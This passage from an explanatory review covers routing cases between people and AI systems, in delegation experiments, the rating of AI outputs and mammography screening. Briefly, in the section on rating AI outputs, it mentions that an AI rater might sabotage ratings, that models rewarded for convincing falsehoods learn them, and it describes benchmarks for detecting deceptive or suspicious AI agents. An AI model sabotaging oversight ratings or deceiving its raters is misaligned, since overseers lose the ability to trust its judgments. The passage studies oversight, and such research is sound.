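These studies tested people's own decisions to delegate. No system estimated how much anyone trusted the machine, so the results don't directly show how well control based on operator trust would work.

These experiments add evidence of a risk with Lee and Moray's equation, which relies on the operator's self-confidence. Fügener and colleagues' participants knew how accurate the machine was overall, and their errors came mainly from misjudging their own ability. A controller that used their stated self-confidence would repeat those misjudgments.

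The classifier is old, and the images showed things that most people recognise. The participants were crowd workers with no special training, and an ophthalmologist may know her own limits better than they did. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training improved metaknowledge only slightly, and one study of physicians in which experts judged their own ability less accurately than novices did. They still recommend repeating the experiments in specialised settings with higher stakes.

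Another limitation of the 87.0% figure is that nobody in the experiment received images from the machine. The people whose answers produced that figure labelled all 100 images in random order, with easy ones mixed in. In a working system, they would have seen only the images the machine was unsure about, which might have tired or discouraged them.

### People who receive the cases

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tested how people perform when a machine chooses which images they classify. Their router estimated human and machine performance separately, as Raghu and colleagues had done. It sent an image to a person when the person's estimated chance of classifying it correctly was higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. The human estimate came from a model of human error trained on crowd workers' answers. The images showed 16 kinds of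 object, such as bears and boats, and were distorted to make them harder for both people and machines.

The 196 participants each labelled 20 images. One group received images that the router had handed over and knew that a machine had chosen them. Another group received images chosen the same way but didn't know that a machine had chosen them. A control group received randomly selected images.

People were right on 84.5% of the handed-over images when they knew about the router and 83.7% when they didn't, a difference that was not significant. The control group was right on 67.1% of its images. The classifier would have been right on 60% of the handed-over images, so the router handed over images on which people had a large advantage. The combined answers of people and classifier were 80.0% accurate, compared with 75.8% for the classifier alone.

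These figures imply that the router handed only about 17% of the images to people. People were about 24.5 points more accurate than the classifier on those images, which accounts for the overall gain of 4.2 points (0.17 × 24.5 ≈ 4.2).

People who received chosen images were also more satisfied and more confident in their ability. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that this greater confidence partly explains the better performance. But they measured confidence after the task, and the chosen images were easier for people than the random ones, so doing well may have made people more confident. Telling people about the router did no harm, which is a more useful finding for a designer. The experiment lasted about ten minutes, so it can't show whether this would hold for a doctor who received selected cases all year.

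### Delegating before seeing the answer

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with more experience of their task. They ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and chose AI teammates for each game from a pool of 16. Entrants in an earlier open competition had built these AI systems on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

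In one part of the game, a moderator read a question whose clues grew easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt to answer. If the answer was wrong, the team lost five points and its chance at the question. Before any question, a team could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from answering for the rest of the game. The team therefore had to decide before seeing the AI's answer whether to let it respond.

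Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. Those teams captured 79% of the gain available to an ideal policy that knew every question and answer in advance. Only 9% of the mutes came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. The ninth team, which was strong, muted too readily and lost points that its AI teammates would have earned. These comparisons rely on estimates, since nobody can know whether a human would have answered a question after an AI had interrupted wrongly.

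People did much better here than in Fügener and colleagues' experiments, but they faced an easier decision. They could watch an AI make mistakes and then decide whether to mute it for the rest of the game, without having to judge whether they or the AI would be right on a particular question. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether they muted it. Teams muted more often on topics where the AI systems were weaker, such as music, but a mute still applied to every later question.

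In the other part of the game, teams gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Always picking a correct AI answer when there was one would have given 77.6%. But where the humans and the AI systems disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to pick the correct answer worked little better than chance. A router relying on those confidence scores would therefore have had trouble with the questions where its choice mattered most.

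### Handing over as models get stronger

A machine that rarely involves a person may be failing to use her abilities, or it may be better placed to do the work itself. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) used a maze game to distinguish these possibilities. A language model and a person each controlled a figure, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or hand the move to the person, with or without a suggested direction.

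The researchers placed the figures so that the model's route was two steps shorter than the person's, the same length, or two steps longer. They also measured how often each model finished mazes alone. The table shows how often the model gave the first move to the person.

| Model | Mazes finished alone | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
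| Qwen 3.8 27B | 98% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 100% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 22% | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models mostly involved the person when she had the advantage. Command R, the weak model, involved her in 42.5% of first moves overall, compared with 27.5% for GPT 5.6 Sol, but its choices didn't track whether she had the advantage. Judging the models by how often they involved the person would have made Command R look like a better collaborator than GPT 5.6 Sol.

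Even the strong models kept the first move about a fifth of the time when the person was closer. When they gave it up, they always suggested a direction, so they shared control more than they delegated it.

This experiment tests comparative allocation, but the comparison is unusually easy because the model could see the whole maze and work out both distances. A router at a clinic has to estimate the doctor's chance of being right. The four human players were authors of the paper, and with four models and one game, the evidence linking ability to selective delegation is only suggestive.

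### Whether today's models know their limits better than people do

Fügener and colleagues' classifier judged its own answers better than their participants judged theirs, but current language models don't reliably have that advantage. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except that Claude models tended to improve.

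Barkan and colleagues then offered the models paid tasks, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many tasks. Fügener and colleagues found much the same pattern in people.

More recent models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal before starting them. Their estimates exceeded their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the smaller models were further off.

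Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had people and two older chatbots predict American football results and estimate how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT's estimates were off by 9.4 points on average and people's by 15.7, while Google's Bard did not differ significantly from people. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, people had better judgment than the AI systems, with 20.0% of their interruptions wrong compared with 29.4%.

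Models can learn to judge their own abilities better. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger system. One of these models chose correctly on 87.8% of mathematics questions, and the training did not reduce its ability to solve them.

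## Two studies of routing in the rating of AI outputs

Language model developers commonly train a model by rewarding answers that raters prefer, and they also check samples of its output for errors and unsafe behaviour. Both tasks require a constant supply of judgments. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they become less reliable as outputs get longer and more technical, so developers increasingly use a second model to rate the first.

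A model that rates outputs may share blind spots with the model it is checking, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that a sufficiently capable rater might sabotage the ratings. Rating errors can also spread, because a model rewarded for convincing false answers learns to give more of them.

Routing suits the work of rating AI outputs well because each rating is a separate case that both a person and a model can handle, and developers can pay specialists to establish the correct answer for a sample. Jain, then at Google DeepMind, tested routing on a single fact-checking task. He later led two studies on wider sets of tasks, where routing helped much less.

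### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. A typical example, from an answer about green lakes, is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated every sentence, and their majority verdict served as ground truth.

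The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web for each, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out the runs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common rating became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61.

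The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and had no special skill in fact-checking. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about five ratings per sentence raised this to 80.6%, although the paper's appendix gives this figure as 84.7%. The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

The router sent a sentence to people when the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, which happened for 280 sentences. The table shows how people and the AI did on those sentences and on the ones where the AI was more confident. The figures for the more confident group can be calculated from the others.

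| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI | People (majority vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Using the human answers for the 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, significantly better than the AI alone. People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, which made up 14.6% of the total, and this accounts for the gain of 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8), or about 30 more correct ratings. If the appendix's figure for human accuracy is correct, people scored about 87% on the confident group, still below the AI.

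Like Chow's rule, this router does not estimate how well people will do. It worked because people's accuracy fell by only 11 points from the confident group of sentences to the uncertain one, while the AI's fell by 32.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be slightly overstated. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, which makes it less likely that the gain was due to chance. Nobody has tested the threshold on new sentences.

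The router also left about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes uncorrected, because it didn't send those sentences to people. Even if people had correctly rated all 280 sentences they were sent, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

### Helping the raters with their cases

The AI had already researched every sentence it handed over, so Jain and colleagues tested whether that research would help people. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw some part of the AI's output. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences, using individual ratings instead of majority votes.

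| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's rating right | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and ratings | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's conclusions did very well when it was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Raters who saw only the evidence were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. This was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, and scored 64.9%. The researchers suspect that people skipped some of the text, which was twice as long as in any other condition.

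When a rater sees the machine's verdict, her trust in the machine can affect the routed result in the cases where the machine is least reliable.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. With the bonus, unaided raters were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI had got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it, but raters who saw the AI's verdicts still followed the wrong ones.

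Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with evidence-only help, enough to take majority votes. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy with routing rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before.

A later wave of experiments supports that suspicion. Individual raters from the same pool, working without help, were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing with their unaided majority votes reached 90.3% accuracy. Adding the evidence raised this to 90.5%, but its effect on the cases sent to people was not significant. The fullest form of help, which included the AI's reasoning, ratings and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Without the confidence, the drop was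 smaller and not significant.

The raters may have learned, or the weaker ones may have stopped coming back, and the data aren't enough to separate the two explanations. The same help had a different value a few rounds later. Routing itself still added two to three points to the AI's accuracy, because the raters had improved as a group and the AI hadn't.

### Fact-checking with a stronger model

Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and an experiment by economists indicates what a better fact-checker would change. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people judge whether statements were true after seeing a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They estimated a function *V*(*x*), the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing a calibrated probability *x* that the statement is true. Under the comparative rule, the system should ask a person only when

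*V*(*x*) ≥ max{*x*, 1 − *x*}.

Suppose the AI rates a statement 95% likely to be true, and people who see that number are right 90% of the time. Asking them then lowers accuracy by five percentage points. The economists found this pattern when the AI was highly confident, and attributed it mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information rather than to any particular distrust of the AI.

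The best design gave confident cases to the machine and uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases gave almost no further improvement. In a second experiment, the researchers ran five designs, and each one's accuracy was within 1.6 points of *V*'s prediction.

The August 2026 version of the paper uses GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities in place of GPT-4o's. The best design still sent people a substantial share of the cases, though much smaller than with GPT-4o, and was only negligibly more accurate than the machine alone. These results are estimates that combine the new model's probabilities with the earlier participants' behaviour. They are consistent with the limit on what a router can gain.

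### Eight tasks that models find hard

Xu and colleagues looked for tasks where stronger models still make mistakes, and tested routing with GPT-5-mini on knowledge questions, long documents, reasoning and deception detection. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. People scored 49.9% on these tasks, 19 points below the model, and the routers left at least 93% of the cases with the model.

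Shi and colleagues then built a larger test on the safety of AI systems, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. They gathered 35,613 ratings from 416 people recruited through Prolific and took the most common answer among three raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered every item five times. People were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, while a perfect router choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%.

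Sonnet and Gemini also each paired better with people than with each other. The two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. A perfect router would have scored 74.9% on the test questions when choosing between the two models, and 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between a person and one of the models.

Real routers captured almost none of this. The researchers evaluated 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a rescaling method, and a pairing of one model with assisted or unassisted raters. For each configuration, they chose the routing policy that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the two parties.

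The table shows one simple policy applied to the 3,163 test questions. The policy compares the agreement among Sonnet's five answers with the agreement among the three raters, then takes the answer from whichever side agreed more. Ties go to Sonnet.

| Dataset | What the rater decides | People | Sonnet | Routed | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Which answers to a question about a culture are true | 71.0% | 72.8% | 74.2% | 83.7% |
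| SafeAgent | Whether a household robot should do or refuse a task | 84.7% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| Attune | Which of two replies the user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's final message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% | 48.0% | 61.5% |
| FACTS | The answer to a factual question | 80.4% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| BBEH-Safety | The answer to a reasoning puzzle | 39.9% | 49.2% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
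| SHADE-Arena | Whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously | about 61% | 68.9% | 69.8% | 84.9% |
| Diff-Aware | The answer to a fairness question | 37.9% | 84.5% | 79.3% | 91.4% |
| All | | 64.6% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 79.1% |

Over the whole test, this policy beat Sonnet by a small but significant 0.9 points. The average of −0.3 comes from a stricter comparison, which measures the router against the better of Sonnet and people on each dataset. On SafeAgent, the policy scored a point higher than Sonnet but more than five points lower than people. The fact-checking study had only one dataset, and the AI did better than people on it, so the two comparisons are the same there. Routing gained 1.6 points over the AI alone in the fact-checking study and 0.9 in the other, so the two studies differ less on this measure than their headline results do.

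Routing case by case was also no better here than routing by task. Assigning all of SafeAgent to people and everything else to Sonnet would have scored about 68.0%. That calculation uses the test answers to choose the assignment, but a developer could make the same choice from a modest sample.

### Why routing gained less

One possible explanation is that the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Shi and colleagues' study than in Jain and colleagues', though the figures don't clearly show this for Sonnet. Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. Jain and colleagues reported no AUROC, but their results at the single cut of 0.62 imply one of about 0.68, and the full range of confidence scores would probably give a higher one.

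However, an AUROC computed over several datasets can be misleading. It rises when a score ranks answers on an easy dataset above answers on a hard one, which doesn't help to choose between two questions from the same dataset. Combining the datasets also made calibration look better. After rescaling, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 to 9 points over all the datasets together but 14 to 18 points within each one.

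Shi and colleagues also tested whether people do better than the machine on cases where its confidence is low. They took the questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, and counted who was right when people and Sonnet differed. On CulturalBench, people were right in 33 of these disagreements and Sonnet in 17. On the reasoning puzzles, people were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. Low confidence therefore coincided with a human advantage on one task and a machine advantage on another, whereas in the fact-checking study it coincided with a human advantage.

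The data also support the explanation that confidently wrong answers never reached a person. On unsafe household tasks, people correctly refused 39 that Sonnet had unanimously accepted, and the policy in the table kept Sonnet's answer every time. The same happened with 18 of Gemini's answers. Across SafeAgent, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, that policy and two routers that read only the question all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five datasets. The fact-checking router also left to the AI the sentences that contained more than half of its errors, but people were less accurate than the AI on the sentences it was left.

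Shi and colleagues fitted their thresholds on training questions pooled from several datasets, and a single router for such different tasks may suit none of them. The fitted threshold kept Gemini's answer 98% of the time, and another fitted policy always chose Gemini. But the policy in the table also fell short, and it requires no fitting. Xu and colleagues had fitted separate thresholds for each group of tasks and gained only 0.4 points. Pooling probably hurt performance somewhat, but Shi and colleagues didn't test separately fitted routers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

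Shi and colleagues admitted a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on a sample, so that people would have errors to correct. The effect of this selection is harder to assess and remains conjecture, because nobody has run the same router on tasks from both sides of the 70% line. In the fact-checking study, the AI could safely keep 85% of the sentences because it was right on 92% of them. A model that is right about half the time has no such block of easy cases, but its mistakes give a router more to gain. One hint in the table is that routing gained most on FACTS, which also involves checking facts and on which Sonnet did well. With Gemini, which scored 89.2% on FACTS, the gain was only 0.4 points.

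The researchers also tried other ways of routing cases. In one, which is close to learning to defer, they trained a router on 794 questions to predict, from a small model's internal state, whether a person or that model would be more likely to be right. It sent 95.8% of questions to people and did better than either alone on only two of the eight datasets. In another, a language model routed questions by following written rules about which ones suit people, and did no better than when it answered every question itself. The rules came from Xu and colleagues' findings, so their failure here suggests that the relative strengths of people and models don't carry over easily from one set of tasks to another.

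### How help made people's errors resemble the model's

Shi and colleagues also gave raters two kinds of help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short justification. In the second, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much. People working alone were right on 62.5% of the items, compared with 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But the effect depended on whether the model was right. Seeing Sonnet's candidates lowered people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and raised it by 7.3 points on those it got right. Gemini's smaller questions lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong and raised it by 11.5 points where it was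 right.

This shift cuts the opportunity, the most that any router could gain, by nearly half. It was 12.7% of all items when people worked unaided. With help, people were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the opportunity fell to 0.347 × 20.6%, or 7.1% of all items.

The help raters received mostly restated the model's own judgment. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller questions on CulturalBench, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

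In one Attune item, a user had asked whether any studies found that music had bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched, while the other had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unaided raters preferred the reply that mentioned the film. All six raters who had help chose the other, as both models had. The researchers picked this case for its large effect. They warn that no rater could see the earlier conversation, so those who followed the models may not have reasoned badly.

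Routing mostly erased the benefit of help where the model was right, because the router was already using the model's answer on 60% to 70% of the items. It didn't remove the harm where the model was wrong. On those items, the routed answers were 7.2 points less accurate when raters had Sonnet's candidates than when they worked unaided. With Gemini's smaller questions the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

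Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted ratings in separate rounds, with no record of random assignment, so differences between the raters could explain part of the pattern. Each kind of help also came from only one model. But Jain and colleagues, who used separate groups over the same period, found the same pattern when they showed raters the AI's conclusions. Xu and colleagues found a milder version. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

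Shi and colleagues did not test showing raters evidence without a verdict, the only form of help that had worked for the fact-checkers. They recommend trying it on answers that models get confidently wrong, and asking raters for their own judgment before showing them advice.

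## Ground truth: where it comes from and when it is missing or out of date

Shi and colleagues could test 260 ways of routing because they had a correct answer for each of their 3,957 items. Clinics, banks and courts have to collect correct answers from their ordinary work, and some arrive years late or never. Gaps and errors in these records carry over to any router trained on them.

### What a training record contains

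A record contains the case, the machine's answer (usually with its confidence), the human's answer and the correct answer. The records below are invented examples from breast screening, in which radiologists check mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer and recall some women for further tests.

| Woman | Machine's score | Radiologists' decision | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | Recall | Cancer, confirmed by biopsy |
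| 2 | 0.08 | No recall | No cancer in the next three years |
| 3 | 0.35 | No recall | Cancer, found 14 months later |
| 4 | 0.74 | No recall | Not yet known |

The machine and the radiologists disagree about woman 4. Disagreements like this one are the most important cases for training a router, but nobody knows yet which side was right.

Designers need the correct answers in the last column for three purposes. To fit the router, they look for cases on which the human is correct more often than the machine. To choose a threshold or one of several fitted routers, they need separate records, because a router can also fit chance patterns in the records it learned from. To check the finished router, they need records not used in either step, and they need new ones for as long as the router stays in use.

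### How CoDoC learned which scores to hand over

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a router that a hospital can add to a diagnostic model it isn't allowed to alter. CoDoC never receives the scan. It learns only which model scores should send a case to the clinicians, and it is trained on the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer for each case.

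The model recalls a patient when its score *z* is at or above a cut-off *θ*. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a system recalls, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system leaves alone. Let *λ* be the weight the hospital puts on sensitivity, with 1 − *λ* on specificity. Let *f*(*z*, *c* | *y*) be how common score *z* and clinicians' decision *c* (1 for recall) are among people whose correct answer is *y* (1 for disease). The advantage of handing over at score *z* is then

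*A*(*z*) = *λ* · *f*(*z*, 1 | 1) − (1 − *λ*) · *f*(*z*, 1 | 0) if *z* < *θ*,

*A*(*z*) = (1 − *λ*) · *f*(*z*, 0 | 0) − *λ* · *f*(*z*, 0 | 1) if *z* ≥ *θ*.

Below the cut-off, the model would recall no one, so handing a case to the clinicians changes the outcome only if they would recall the patient. That is a gain if the patient is sick and a loss if the patient is healthy. Above the cut-off, handing over changes the outcome only if the clinicians would overrule the model's recall. CoDoC hands over wherever *A*(*z*) is positive.

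Suppose *λ* is 0.5, and a band of scores just below the cut-off contains 10% of women with cancer and 1% of women without. Clinicians would recall 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without. Handing the band to clinicians is worth 0.5 × 0.06 − 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0295, so CoDoC hands it over. The lowest band contains 2% of women with cancer and 60% of women without. Clinicians would recall 40% of those with cancer and 4% of those without. Handing over this band is worth 0.5 × 0.008 − 0.5 × 0.024 = −0.008, so CoDoC leaves it to the model.

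Cancers are rare in screening, so the counts behind these figures can be very small. A simple search for the best range then finds many that do equally well on the records, with no basis for choosing between them. Dvijotham and colleagues replaced the raw counts with smooth curves, which cross zero at definite points. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large sets of records, but smoothing did better on small ones.

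Each step can take thousands of records. With the UK data, the researchers fitted the router on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose among fitted versions. They then tested the router once, on mammograms from 25,856 women, of whom 414 developed cancer within 39 months. The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for this test and three others.

| Test | Clinicians | Model alone | With CoDoC |
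|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| US mammograms, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 3 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, manufacturer 5 | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In the UK test, CoDoC also cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The paper's summary gives a 25% fall in false positives, but the fall calculated from the two specificities is about 20%. The US test included only about 30 women with cancer, so the ten-point gap in sensitivity between the model and the clinicians is a difference of three women.

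The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka. CoDoC improved on three of the five commercial models but not significantly on the two strongest, which include manufacturer 5's. To find out whether any router based on the score could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC hand over cases in up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it to the test answers. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on those two models alone.

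These tests of CoDoC were all simulations on old records. The ground truth also varied in quality. Everyone in the Dhaka data had a laboratory test for tuberculosis regardless of how their X-ray was read, but women in breast screening programmes have a biopsy only if someone finds a reason to do one.

### Sharing mammograms between radiologists and AI

More recent studies have tested this kind of sharing on many more women, some in working clinics. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch simulation on 41,469 past examinations. The AI gave each examination a probability of cancer and, because that probability was often overconfident, a separate measure of its uncertainty. It decided alone when it was certain, and two radiologists read the rest.

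*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. The AI marked examinations that it classified as normal with high confidence, and raised an alert if a radiologist judged normal an examination that it had rated highly suspicious. It left the uncertain ones unmarked. Radiologists still read every examination.

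A 2026 trial went further and did not send radiologists the examinations that the AI rated low-risk, about two-thirds of the total (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). The detailed figures in the table come from a summary by France's Institut national du cancer.

| Study | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Women recalled | Radiologists' reading |
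|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 6.6 and 6.7 | 23.6 and 23.9 per 1,000 | Down 38% |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000 | Every examination |
| Allegretto | 7.3 and 6.3 | Up 14.8% | Down 63.6% |

In the German study, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, so the result doesn't come from a randomised trial. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read each examination and what the AI had predicted. They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI marked normal, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group.

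*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest evidence, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

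None of these systems estimates how likely the radiologists are to be right on a particular mammogram. They divide the work by the machine's score or certainty, as Chow's rule does. In the Dutch simulation, the radiologists weren't worse than the AI on the examinations it kept. Two radiologists would have caught 88.9% of the cancers in them, compared with the AI's 85.4%. Letting the AI keep these examinations saved reading time without noticeably changing the overall result.

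### When the human's decision determines what anyone learns

A lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan. A judge who detains a defendant until trial doesn't learn whether the defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call these selective labels, because the human's own decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

Selective labels leave out one of the two kinds of mistake the human can make. A loan's outcome is known only if the loan officer approved it, so the records show the bad loans she made but not the good ones she refused. A router trained on these records can learn that the machine would have been right to refuse some loans she approved, but not that it would have been right to approve some she refused.

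Screening has a milder version of the problem. As Eisemann and colleagues point out, old records leave the outcome uncertain for women whom only the AI flagged, because nobody sent them for further tests. The AI may have raised a false alarm or found a cancer that the radiologists missed.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to train a router from such logged decisions. Each record holds the case, the action someone took and the reward that followed, such as the profit on a loan at a given interest rate. The method trains the router and the machine's policy together, so that the policy is fitted mainly to cases the human handles badly. To estimate the reward from actions people seldom took, it uses inverse propensity weighting, which gives a record more weight the less likely its action was.

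Suppose 100 applicants have identical recorded details, and a loan officer approved 20 of them, of whom 12 repaid. Her chance of approving such an applicant was 0.2, so each approved applicant counts as 1/0.2 = 5. An estimated 12 × 5 = 60 of the 100 would have repaid if she had approved them all.

This works only if her choice among the 100 was as good as random. She must also have approved at least a few applicants of each kind, because the method divides by the approval rate, which can't be zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that when people always make the same choice about some kind of case, their consistency may reflect expertise, and use that consistency to make the system more reliable. This helps if every officer refuses an applicant because they all know something about the business, but if they refuse because of a shared prejudice, the router is trained on that prejudice as if it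 were expertise.

An organisation can also collect some of the missing outcomes itself. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior radiologists re-examined any mammogram that the human readers had passed but the AI had flagged for recall. This yields outcomes for some of the women whom only the AI flagged, assuming the senior radiologists can recognise what their colleagues missed. A bank could similarly approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and accept the losses in exchange for the data. Releasing defendants at random to collect outcomes would be much harder to justify.

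### Decisions based on facts nobody recorded

The loan officer probably didn't choose 20 of those 100 applicants at random. She may have met them and noticed who had a realistic plan. If so, the 80 she refused would repay less often than the 20 she approved, and the estimate of 60 in 100 would be too high. Statisticians call an unrecorded influence on both the decision and the outcome a hidden confounder.

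Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, propose handing over cases where hidden facts could change the answer. They value a policy *π* by

*V*(*π*) = E[ 1{*π*(*X*) ≠ ⊥} · *Y*(*π*(*X*)) + 1{*π*(*X*) = ⊥} · *Y*(*A*) ],

where *Y*(*a*) is the outcome that would follow action *a*, *A* is the action the expert took in the records, and ⊥ means handing over. The formula assumes that the expert who receives the cases is the one who made the old decisions and will decide as she did then.

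The method limits how much the hidden facts can matter. Let *e*(*x*) be the chance of approval given the recorded details, and *e*(*x*, *u*) the chance given the hidden facts *u* as well. The assumption is that

1/*Λ* ≤ [*e*(*x*, *u*) / (1 − *e*(*x*, *u*))] ÷ [*e*(*x*) / (1 − *e*(*x*))] ≤ *Λ*,

so hidden facts can multiply or divide the odds of approval by at most *Λ*. With *Λ* = 1, they don't matter at all.

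If *Λ* = 2 in the loan example, the officer's odds of approving any one applicant lie between half and double the average odds of 0.25, so the chance of approval is between 1/9 and 1/3. Each approved applicant then stands for between three and nine people instead of exactly five, and together they must still stand for 100. The repayment rate is lowest, at 36%, if the 12 who repaid stand for three people each, and highest, at 76%, if the eight who defaulted stand for three each.

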